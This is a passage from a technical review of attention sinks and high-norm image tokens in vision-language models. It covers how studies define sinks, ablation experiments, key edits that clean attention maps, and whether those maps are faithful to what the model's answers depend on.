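| The same, after subtracting the average image key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The most reliable measurement compares directions. With *k<sub>j</sub>* as the key of image token *j*, *k<sub>t</sub>* as the text sink's key and *k̄* as the average image key, it is

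$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar{k}) \cdot (k_t-\bar{k})}{\|k_j-\bar{k}\| \, \|k_t-\bar{k}\|}$$

averaged over the heads' keys. Subtracting the average removes an offset that all image keys share. In the sink-bearing models other than Gemma-4, the median sink scored between 0.95 and 1.00, while ordinary image tokens stayed near zero.

This measurement succeeds partly because the researchers define sinks by attention, and a token's key determines how much attention it receives. If the question's queries match the text sink's key, they will also match an image key that points the same way. The relationship is causal, since copying the text sink's key into eight random image tokens gave them at least 91% of the image attention in all four models the team edited. This does not explain why certain image tokens acquire such keys, and the encoder could be part of the reason.

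The norm scored lowest, at 25, on Gemma-4-E2B, where sinks usually have lower norms than other tokens. It scored at least 99 on Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. A high norm inside the language model is therefore a good sign of a sink in some model families but misleading in others. These figures don't cover the norm in the encoder, which Luo and colleagues measured.

They also don't test the rule from Kang and colleagues, although Zhang and colleagues treat the norm as its counterpart. A token could meet that rule without having an unusual norm, because in a vector with 4,096 entries, a single spike can reach the threshold of 20 while making the vector only about 5% longer.

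A detector can have a high AUC and still pick the wrong tokens. When an image has thousands of tokens and only three sinks, dozens of ordinary tokens can outrank the sinks and the AUC can still round to 100. This happened in Gemma-4. Of the k top-ranked tokens in an image with k sinks, 61% were sinks in the 12B model and only 7% in E2B, compared with 99% in the two larger Qwen3-VL models.

### Why the studies count different tokens

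Much of the disagreement comes from the use of one name for tokens that researchers selected by different rules.

| Study | Rule for a sink |
|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Value of at least 20 in the text sink's dimensions, relative to the token's root mean square |
| Luo and colleagues | Norm above 100 in the encoder, or the rule from Kang and colleagues |
| Choi and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Raw value of at least 60 in encoder dimension 650, or at least 20 in language-model dimension 2533 |
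| Fan and colleagues | Norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, or the rule from Kang and colleagues |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least 100 times an equal share of image attention, outside the relevant object |

Two of these rules use a cutoff of 20, but they apply it to different quantities. Choi and colleagues apply it to the raw value, without dividing by the token's root mean square, so a token can pass the cutoff because its whole vector has grown. They saw this in LLaVA-OneVision, where they used a cutoff of 50. In layers 20 to 22, the number of sinks that arose in the language model increased to 50 to 100 per layer, up from one to five, and they attribute the increase to the cutoff.

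The attention rule from Zhang and colleagues is much stricter for a model like LLaVA-1.5 than for Qwen3-VL. With 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, an equal share is 0.17%, and a sink would need over 17% of the image attention. The sinks that Luo and colleagues studied, which form in the language model, averaged 1.27%, about seven times an equal share. Individual layers may have much higher peaks, but by this average LLaVA-1.5 could count as having no sinks. In Qwen3-VL, a V\* image has about 3,300 tokens, so the rule requires only 3%.

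The choice of layer also matters. *SAGE* (2026) compares attention maps for three prompts and finds that attention in the early and final layers concentrates on nearly the same regions each time, while attention in the middle layers follows the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the most-attended image token never lay on the relevant object at the peak layer, the 30th of 36, but did for 80% of images at the best layer. Averaging over all layers and using only the peak layer can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model.

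Zhang and colleagues applied the same definition to both InternVL models, so differing definitions cannot explain the contrast between them. The contrast also does not refute the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which changing only the encoder cleared a different model's map. Both results make sense if the encoder makes certain tokens unusual and the language model determines how strongly its heads respond to them. Adding a test-time register to InternVL3.5's encoder would test this directly. If the sinks disappeared, the encoder's outliers would be necessary for them, even though the same encoder produces almost no sinks when paired with Qwen2.5.

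## What happens to answers when high-norm tokens are removed

A token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. A more direct test of its influence is to remove its content and see whether the answer changes. Several teams have done this with high-norm tokens and visual sinks in vision-language models. Most found almost no effect, but one found that a few high-norm tokens can be enough for the model to answer some questions.

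### Why researchers replace tokens with an average

Replacing an image token with zeros gives the language model a vector unlike any it saw in training, so a wrong answer could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. This effect can be large. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, setting a few massive activations to zero ruined the model's performance, while setting them to their averages barely changed it.

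Neo and colleagues therefore used mean ablation on LLaVA-1.5. They averaged the image tokens of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a single vector, replaced every token they wanted to test with that vector, and left the others unchanged.

The average contains nothing specific to the image being tested, but it still resembles an image token. It is shorter than a typical image token because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

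The replacement happens between the projector and the language model's first layer. The encoder has already run by then, so the test cannot show whether it needed its outliers. OpenCLIP evidently needed them, or a substitute, since its accuracy fell by nearly 16 points when Jiang and colleagues suppressed them.

### Object tokens and high-norm tokens in LLaVA-1.5

A model can often guess an object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from a monitor on the desk. To exclude such guesses, Neo and colleagues made a second version of each photograph with the object covered in noise. They kept only the photographs where the model identified the object in the original but not in the covered version. They also chose simple scenes with a single, small instance of the object.

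They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the description named the object. They also asked it whether the object was present and, for 100 hand-picked images, asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
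| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Random | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The object's tokens and their neighbours matter far more than an equal number of random tokens. They also matter more than 40 tokens picked by integrated gradients, whose removal spoiled about half of the descriptions and open answers.

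The comparison with high-norm tokens is less even, because it compares 33 tokens with three. Per token replaced, the object tokens alone spoiled about 2.6% of the descriptions and the high-norm tokens about 1.7%, a much smaller gap than in the raw percentages. This correction is rough, because the effects of replacing individual tokens may not add up.

The sample also seems to be small. The filtered dataset has 4,318 images, but the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for object and high-norm tokens are all multiples of 1/39 in the first two tests and of 1/90 in the third. If the description test used 39 images, 5.1% is two images, and a 95% confidence interval extends to about 17%. The percentages for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are multiples of a smaller fraction in the first two tests, so that sample was probably larger. Replacing high-norm tokens in LLaVA-Phi spoiled 7.6% of descriptions, compared with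 3.7% for five random tokens and 82.9% for the object and its adjacent tokens.

The yes/no result means little by itself, because replacing 250 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens at random also changed no yes/no answers. The test could therefore hardly have detected a contribution from three tokens.

### Larger tests on newer models

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and added LLaVA-13B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used an inpainting network to replace each target object with plausible background, and kept only the objects that all three models recognised in the original photograph but not in the edited one. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

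They asked each model to list the objects in the image (classification) and to give the coordinates of a box around the target (localisation). A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box reached a set threshold, and they averaged the success rate over three thresholds. Like Neo and colleagues, they classed a token as high-norm if its norm was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing a similar number of random tokens instead of the high-norm ones.

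| Model and task | Original, % | Object tokens replaced | High-norm tokens replaced | Random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, localisation | 35.3 | 5.9 | 35.1 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, classification | 58.1 | 19.4 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-13B, localisation | 47.0 | 7.4 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-13B, classification | 65.3 | 31.4 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, localisation | 72.6 | 11.3 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
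| InternVL3.5-8B, classification | 83.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 | 83.3 |

In LLaVA-7B, replacing the object tokens lowered the localisation score by 29.4 points and the classification score by 38.7. Replacing the high-norm tokens lowered localisation by 0.3 points and raised classification by 1.4. The rise is probably not important, because shuffling all the image tokens raised this model's classification by 4.3.

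The object and high-norm sets again differ in size, at about 8% and 1% of the tokens in the LLaVA models. But replacing a random 8% of tokens lowered LLaVA-7B's localisation score by only 0.2 points and its classification score by 1.5, so set size cannot explain the object result. Replacing the 1% of tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the same scores by 3.8 and 5.4 points. High-norm tokens therefore mattered less than some other sets of the same size, and no more than random ones.

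Satellite images gave a different result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GeoLLaVA-8K*, ran a similar ablation on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,189 question-answer pairs about aerial scenes. Replacing an average of 3.6 high-norm tokens spoiled 18.1% of descriptions and 9.7% of answers. Replacing 26.5 object tokens spoiled 34.9% of descriptions and 24.8% of answers. Per token, the high-norm tokens had about three to four times the effect of the object tokens. Large uniform areas, such as sea or forest, may give the encoder more places to store information about the scene, but the experiment did not test this. An auditor should therefore not assume that results on everyday photographs apply to other kinds of image.

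### Blocking attention to visual sinks

Kang and colleagues tested visual sinks, the visual tokens that have spikes in the same dimensions as the text sink. These mostly form inside the language model, so they are largely different tokens from the encoder's outliers. The team left them in place but stopped the text from attending to them. In each layer, they set the attention score from every text token to every visual sink to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero after softmax and scales up the rest.

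Blocking the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B barely changed its performance on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present in an image. But blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered performance markedly.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the random control is not quite equivalent. The sinks stay in nearly the same places from layer to layer, but the team drew new random tokens at each layer. With eight tokens per layer, about a third of all image tokens would be blocked at least once over 30 layers. They also warn that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. This may explain some of the damage in the control, especially since Neo and colleagues replaced 250 random tokens without changing a yes/no answer.

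The sinks could also still influence the answer indirectly, because the block applies only to text tokens. Image tokens that come later in the sequence can attend to a sink and pass on what they receive. This makes the test weaker than replacing the tokens before they reach the language model. However, Kang and colleagues found independent support by measuring how much each image token adds to the text tokens, accounting for both attention weight and value. The sinks added much less than other image tokens.

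Fan and colleagues blocked the indirect route by deleting the sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input. The model originally averaged 52.7 across a range of benchmarks. It averaged 52.7 without the sinks that form in the language model, 52.8 without those from the encoder, and 52.8 without either kind. No group of benchmarks, including those on reading text in images and on visual detail, fell by more than 0.2 points.

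Language models normally perform much worse without their attention sinks, as Xiao and colleagues showed by deleting the first tokens of a long text. But removing the visual sinks that form in LLaVA's language model is harmless, partly because other sinks can replace them. Fan and colleagues found that after this removal, the attention moved to text sinks in the system prompt.

Not all attention to sinks is surplus. Kang and colleagues also moved 60% of the attention on visual and text sinks to other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that focus on the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MME, a broad benchmark, rose from 1,495.5 to 1,513.8. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. This failure shows that many heads depend on having some sink, but it doesn't show that the visual sinks were needed, because the text sinks lost attention too.

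### Answering questions from the encoder's sinks alone

Luo and colleagues view the encoder's high-norm tokens more favourably. They collected 600 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much the question depended on the whole scene. They called a task global if the image was simple, local if the image was complex and the question concerned a detail, and mixed otherwise.

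They then gave the language model either only the encoder's sinks, usually three to five tokens, or only the other image tokens. The model did well on global tasks with the sinks alone, but it did better on local tasks when the sinks were missing.

More detailed scores come from a version of LLaVA-7B that the team retrained with two projectors, one for sinks and one for all other tokens. This model normally receives both kinds of token, with the sinks moved to the front. MME scores run up to 200 per task, and the other scores are percentages.

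| Questions | All image tokens | Sinks only | All except sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, geometry | 23.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| MathVista, algebra | 26.7 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| MathVista, logic | 13.5 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| MME, reasoning about code | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| MME, position of objects | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |
| ScienceQA | 69.6 | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| MMMU, college-level questions | 36.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 |

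Surprisingly, the model does better at geometry with a handful of tokens than with the whole image. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the sinks hold a useful summary and that the two kinds of token interfere with each other. But some of the gains are weak evidence. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/37, so the improvement there is probably three questions. MME asks two yes/no questions about each image, and random guessing earns about 75 points, so all three scores on code are no better than chance. The comparison also lacks a run without any image, which would show how many of the mathematics questions the model can answer from their wording alone.

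The sinks contain a good deal of information about what is in the image and very little about where it is. When the ordinary LLaVA-7B used only the sinks, its MME score fell from 133.3 to 55.0 for object position and from 160.0 to 60.0 for counting. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes on averaged CLIP tokens to identify the object, out of ten classes, and the quarter of the image it was in. Accuracy for the object was 86.5% from sinks and 51.2% from other tokens. Accuracy for the quarter was 31.0% from sinks and 29.5% from other tokens, with chance at 25%.

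### Why the results differ

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) notes that in vision-language models, a sink's content depends on whether it comes from the encoder or forms in the language model. Kang and colleagues mainly tested sinks that form in the language model, so their result does not contradict Luo and colleagues' result.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the sinks are sufficient for an answer by giving the model only the sinks, and whether they are necessary by removing them. The removal results, in the last column of their table, are the ones comparable to the ablations. Without the sinks, the retrained model lost at most 2.9 percentage points, and it gained slightly on object position. These results broadly agree with those of Fan and colleagues. The sinks can support some answers, but the model rarely needs them when it has the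 rest of the image.

The choice of task adds to the apparent conflict. Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. asked about individual objects and kept only cases where the model could not infer the object from the scene. This is a good way to exclude guessing, but it also excludes many cases where a summary of the scene would have helped.

The effect of an ablation can depend on the task even when the tokens lie on the object itself. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs of two household items and asked where one was relative to the other. Replacing the first object's tokens with identical average tokens cut the model's success at drawing a box around it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the spatial relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Anyone who had tested only the relation would have concluded that the object's tokens hardly matter.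 Accuracy on the relation may have stayed high because the block of identical tokens marks where the object had been.

Finally, the teams may not have removed the same tokens. Luo and colleagues measured norms in the encoder. Neo and colleagues describe selecting "visual tokens", their term for the projector's output, and the projector changes norms. Neither team reports how much their selections overlap. Fan and colleagues used a later encoder layer than LLaVA does, which can also matter. Luo and colleagues found much weaker sink signals in InternVL2.5, which they attribute to its use of the encoder's final layer. If the same is true of InternVL3.5, this could be one reason replacing its high-norm tokens had no effect.

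### When the same information is in several places

Suppose a high-norm token and the tokens on a dog each contain enough information for the model to answer "dog". Removing either source alone leaves the answer intact, so ablating them one at a time would give each an importance of zero. We would have to remove both to see that the model was using them. The registers of DINOv2-small behave similarly. Varma and colleagues could average one of the four without harm, but not two.

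High-norm tokens plausibly contain this kind of duplication. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SinkPruner*, found that they are extremely similar to one another. The team's method for discarding most image tokens to save computation therefore averages the high-norm tokens into one, reasoning that this loses little information. But for duplication to explain the ablation results, other image tokens would have to contain the same information too, because the ablations replaced all the high-norm tokens at once.

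Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of LLaVA's image tokens can be removed without any loss of performance. Most of those are neither high-norm tokens nor sinks, so harmless removal isn't unique to high-norm tokens. If removing a token has no effect, the token may be empty, or it may contain information that the model doesn't use or can get elsewhere.

The object ablations give some evidence that copies exist. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens and two rings of neighbours, which together made up a fifth of the image in LLaVA-7B. LLaVA-7B still named the object in 10.6% of cases, and InternVL3.5 did so in 20.7%. Their filter had excluded objects that the models could guess from the background, so tokens farther away must have contained some trace of the object. Those could be the high-norm tokens or ordinary background tokens into which the encoder had spread the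 information.

Neither Schaumlöffel and colleagues nor Neo and colleagues report replacing the object tokens and the high-norm tokens together. If that did more damage than replacing the object tokens plus a few random ones, it would show that the high-norm tokens serve as a backup. Anyone running this test would also have to account for the language model writing new information into the replaced tokens. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found background tokens that decoded to numbers, possibly the count of apples. When they replaced these tokens at the input, the description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared in later layers, so the language model had apparently written them there.

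## How attention maps change when the sinks are removed

Most models answer nearly as well without their visual sinks, even though these tokens can be the brightest spots in the attention map. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose an attention head processes a photograph of a dog in front of a wall. One sink token on the wall receives 30% of the attention on the image, but its value vector is a twentieth of the normal length. The dog covers twelve tokens with value vectors of normal length, and each receives 1.5% of the attention.

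Plotting software usually scales a map so that the patch with the most attention has full brightness. The sink then appears at 100% brightness and each patch of the dog at 1.5/30, or 5%. The dog nearly disappears, and a viewer would conclude that the head did not attend to it.

Each token adds its value vector, multiplied by its weight, to the head's output. If a normal value vector has length 1, the sink adds a vector of length 0.30 × 1/20 = 0.015. Each dog token adds a vector of the same length, 0.015 × 1. If the vectors from the dog's twelve tokens point in the same direction, together they add a vector of length 0.18, twelve times as long as the sink's.

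### Weighting attention by value length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a paper on transformers for text, proposes measuring attention in this way. It replaces the weight with the length of the weighted vector:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Here *f(x<sub>j</sub>)* is the vector that token *j* would add if it received all of the attention. In the example, a map of these lengths would show the wall patch and every dog patch at the same brightness. The dog would be easy to see, but one misleading patch would remain.

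Length also doesn't measure direction. Two long contributions can cancel, and a contribution may matter little if it points the same way as one the text sink already supplies.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, used a similar measure to decide which image tokens LLaVA-1.5-7B can do without. For each image token, they set the weight that the last prompt token gives it to zero, without changing the other weights, and measured how far the attention output moved. This distance is therefore the length of the removed contribution, taken over all heads.

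The model scored 61.3 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, when a value-based method chose about ten of the 576 image tokens, and 60.3 when ten tokens were chosen by attention weight. On MM-Vet, which asks for longer answers, the scores were 31.9 and 25.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the values, because the value-based method also adjusted the number of tokens and the layer for each image.

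### Editing the sinks' keys

Value weighting changes the displayed map but not the model. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the model's attention. They had found that the keys of visual sinks point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so they removed the component in that direction from each key.

Let *û* be the text sink's key scaled to length one. The product *k<sub>j</sub>* · *û* then measures how far the key of token *j* extends in the text sink's direction. In every layer, the edit selects the image tokens whose keys have a centred cosine similarity above 0.5 with the text sink's key, and changes each of these keys to

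$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - \operatorname{median}_{j'}(k_{j'} \cdot \hat{u})\right)\hat{u}$$

where the median runs over all image tokens. The edited key extends exactly as far in this direction as that of a typical image token. Queries and values stay the same, so the token keeps its content and loses only its extra pull on attention. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer pass the cutoff, the edit skips that layer, since the alignment then belongs to the image as a whole and not to a few sinks.

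Using the median rather than zero matters in Pixtral because its image keys generally point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component in that direction would still stand out. When the team set the component to zero, the sink's share of image attention fell from 49% to 25%. Moving the component to the median reduced the share to zero.

### Clean maps and unchanged answers

The table shows the effect on V\*, the benchmark of small details in large images, for the four models with strong visual sinks and no sliding window. The first two columns describe each unedited model at its peak layer. The output column compares the length of the sinks' combined contribution with that of the full attention output.

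| Model | Sinks' share of image attention, % | Sinks' contribution to output, % | Text sink's share of question attention, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 | 11 | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 13 | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29 | 3 | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77 | 16 | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 |

The attention that the sinks lose returns to the text sink. This changes little because it replaces one small contribution with a similar one. The sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

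Averaged over the probed layers, the most-attended image token never fell on the relevant object in any of the four models before the edit. After the edit, it did in 47% of images for Qwen3-VL-8B, 41% for Qwen3-VL-4B, 72% for InternVL3.5-8B and 16% for Pixtral. The object received no more attention than before. As in the dog example, it was already faintly visible in the map, and it became the brightest region once the sinks were removed.

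The unchanged answers also matter for the explanation, because if the edit had altered them, the cleaned map would describe a different model from the one under study. Accuracy is a coarse check, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the first answer token with and without the edit, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was at most 0.004 in these four models. They also followed InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral through up to 192 tokens of reasoning, and the differences stayed small and did not grow.

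### Simpler ways to clean the map

Deleting the brightest spots from the finished attention map located the object less often than the key edit did. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blanking every image token that received more than 100 times an equal share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest remaining token fell on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% after the key edit when they averaged over the same layers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 18% and 66%.

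A fixed cutoff misses the weaker sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about three tokens per image had keys as closely aligned with the text sink's key as those of the stronger sinks, but received only 10 to 100 times an equal share of attention. Lowering the cutoff to 10 times an equal share can also remove tokens on the object. In models without strong sinks, blanking makes the maps worse. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above the higher cutoff lay on the object, and blanking them lowered the share of images with a correct brightest token from 62% to 50%.

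Kang and colleagues had moved attention from the sinks to other image tokens. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this in Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. A map can therefore show far more attention on the right object even when the model's answers are no more accurate. Moving the attention also changed the answers more than the key edit did.

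The key edit lowered the V\* accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B from 68% to 61%, and its accuracy on two sets of high-resolution photographs by 13 to 14 points. In layer 2, the edit moved weakly aligned tokens to the median, which created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the attention it would get if all tokens shared attention equally. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought V\* accuracy back to 65%, close to the 66% that the unedited model scored on a second run.

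### Choosing where to zoom in

A practical test of an attention map is whether a program can use it to find the relevant part of an image. Zhang and colleagues let models reason about a question until the next token became uncertain, then inserted an enlarged crop of the region that received the most attention. The crop window was a third as wide and a third as tall as the image, so a randomly placed window would contain the object about one time in nine.

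The map came from two layers near the middle of the language model. The edited model produced only the map, and the unedited model wrote the answer. The table gives the percentage of inserted crops on V\* that contained the centre of the relevant object.

| Model | Raw map | Cleaned map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 | 90 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8 | 89 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13 | 38 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80 | 88 |
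| InternVL3-8B | 91 | 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82 | 76 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map. The raw maps of Qwen3-VL-4B and Pixtral were about as useful as a random choice. Cleaning did not help InternVL3-8B or Qwen3-VL-2B, which have weak sinks or none.

The effect on answers was smaller. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the cleaned map raised V\* accuracy by 3.7 points and crops from the raw map by 2.1, a difference of three questions out of 191. The evidence is stronger on the larger HR-Bench 4K, where the gains were 4.1 and 0.8 points. Across 28 model-benchmark combinations, the average gain was 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. The cleaned map was significantly better in seven of them and never significantly worse.

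### Gemma-4's image sinks

The key edit doesn't work in Gemma-4, where image tokens act as sinks in place of a text sink that the question tokens cannot attend to in most layers. After the edit, the strongest image token in Gemma-4-E2B still received 39% of the image attention, down from 41%.

These sinks have values of ordinary length, so in the three Gemma-4 models their combined contribution was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the full attention output. It can be longer than the full output because the other contributions partly cancel it. Removing it greatly changed the output's direction, and the cosine similarity to the original output was 0.67 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.02 in Gemma-4-E2B.

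Deleting these bright spots from the map would therefore hide a real influence. But that influence doesn't mean the token describes its patch. If the token stands in for the text sink, it may add nearly the same vector for every image, though nobody has tested this.

The edit also affected the final answers unevenly. On V\*, it produced a KL divergence of 0.53 in Gemma-4-12B, more than a hundred times that of the four models above. On HR-Bench 4K, it produced at most 0.002 in any Gemma-4 model. Zhang and colleagues say they have not determined why.

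For their crops, they instead used Gemma-4's unedited attention map from the few layers without a sliding window. These crops contained the object in 84% of cases for the 12B model, 75% for E4B and 50% for E2B. They chose the layers using some of the same V\* images, so these scores may be slightly too high.

### Scoring encoder maps against object outlines

Jiang and colleagues measured how attention maps in the vision encoder change when a test-time register absorbs the outliers. For each of 4,276 ImageNet photographs, they turned the last-layer attention map of [CLS] into a black-and-white mask of object and background and compared it with human-drawn outlines.

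Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels that the map correctly assigns to object or background.

| Encoder | Mean IoU, % | Pixel accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP with test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 |
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2 with test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 |
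| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |

IoU and pixel accuracy conflict for OpenCLIP and for DINOv2 with trained registers. If an object covers 10% of an image, a map that marks a third of the object and nothing else has an IoU of 33% and a pixel accuracy of 93%. A map that marks the whole object and an equal area of background has a higher IoU, 50%, but a lower pixel accuracy, 90%. The version with trained registers may mark too little of the object, like the first map.

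Its map also leaves out the attention that [CLS] gives to the registers. Lappe and Giese found that, in a model of this size, [CLS] attends more to the registers than to the patches.

OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points of IoU, whereas DINOv2 gained only 0.6 from the same kind of edit. Jiang and colleagues suspect that OpenCLIP benefits more because its original maps have more artifacts. But removing the spots evidently changes how a map looks much more than it changed DINOv2's score.

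### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would consider relevant, and faithful if it highlights what the model's output depended on. Outlines and target boxes measure only plausibility, because someone can draw them without running the model.

The skin lesion classifier discussed earlier relies on a ruler next to the lesion. A map that highlights the ruler would expose this fault but score zero against a doctor's outline of the lesion, while a map that highlights the lesion would score well despite being wrong about the model. An auditor who picked an explanation method by its IoU could end up with the one that hides such faults best.

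The same reasoning applies to the cleaned maps. OpenCLIP classified images equally well with and without the test-time register, so its higher IoU with the register doesn't mean that it relies more on the object. The crops from Qwen3-VL-8B show that the cleaned map can locate the object, but not that the model's original answer depended on the object. The better evidence on faithfulness is that the sinks contribute little to the attention output and that the answers survive their removal. This justifies removing the sinks from the map, but it doesn't show that the remaining bright patches caused the answer.

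A direct test of an attention map is to remove the region it highlights from the image and ask the question again. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B this way. It covered each map's highest-ranked cells, an eighth of the image, with grey and counted how many correct answers changed. TextVQA contains questions about writing in images, and GQA about objects and their relations.

| Region covered | TextVQA answers changed, % | GQA answers changed, % |
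|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, selected layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Highest attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Highest in the AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

An AnswerMap is made by showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time and asking whether the strip contains what the question is about. Regions chosen this way mattered far more than those chosen by attention. On GQA, the regions chosen by attention did no better than random ones. The comparison used raw attention, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the sinks caused. Running the same test on a map cleaned with the key edit would show whether cleaning makes the map more faithful or only more plausible.

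*AnswerMap* also checks whether each map is bright where the model points when asked to locate an object. Attention had an AUC of 0.38 at the selected layer, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The last layer scored higher, at 0.46, and in Qwen3-VL-8B attention reached 0.63. The case that attention fails this test at every layer is therefore weaker than it would seem from the 0.38 alone.

Researchers have also applied both standards together in medicine, where a misleading map could do harm. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) requires a heatmap for a chest X-ray to overlap the marked finding more than displaced or random boxes do, and requires the output to change when the highlighted patches are covered. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all, so the difficulty of the images can't explain all the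 failures.

A map may also highlight the right place when the answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right evidence but fail to use it. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention is and whether the answer is correct, over 3,090 examples. A sharp map is therefore no reason to trust a particular answer. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so models evidently need the information in those patches.

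### Layers where the map hardly matters

Even a map without sinks can come from a layer where attention to the image has little effect. *VisiPruner* moved all the text-to-image attention in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B to a single image token chosen at random. The model scored 61.98 on GQA, compared with 61.95 originally. A map from these layers could therefore show one arbitrary bright patch without any loss of accuracy on GQA.

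The middle layers are different: when Fan and colleagues blocked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9 to 15, the score fell to 54.09, while blocking the 10% with the least attention left it at 61.93. From layer 26 of 32 onwards, they could discard all image tokens with almost no loss in performance.

*SAGE* provides a way to find the layers whose maps follow the question. For each layer, it takes the 5% of image tokens with the most attention and measures how much this set overlaps between different prompts about the same image. It also stacks the attention scores from many prompts into a matrix with singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on, and computes

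$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A value near one means that a single fixed pattern accounts for nearly all the scores, whatever the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the correlation between the two measures across layers was between 0.89 and 0.94.

Both measures were lowest in layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5, so attention depended most on the prompt there. But Fan and colleagues found that, on average, the image tokens they had kept stopped having a measurable influence at about that depth. A map can thus change with the question and still show attention that contributes little to the answer.

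Directing attention in layer 24 to the right part of the image can improve the model's answers. *SAGE* raised the attention scores of image tokens in a region marked by a separate vision model and lowered the scores of all others. The TextVQA score rose from 44.0 to 54.6 with the marked region and fell to 43.1 with a random region of the same size. This shows what the model can use at that depth, which may be more than it normally uses.

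Heads within a layer also differ. In the models with sinks, Zhang and colleagues found that heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the object less than an equal share. Heads that gave sinks less than half of their image attention gave the object 10 to 30 times an equal share. Averaging over heads mixes the two groups, so removing the sinks mainly reveals the attention the second group was already giving the object.

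### The sink direction in ordinary tokens

Removing the sinks doesn't remove everything that raises a patch's attention for reasons unrelated to the question. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, showed that the text sink's key direction also affects ordinary image and question tokens. They split the attention score of token *j* into two parts:

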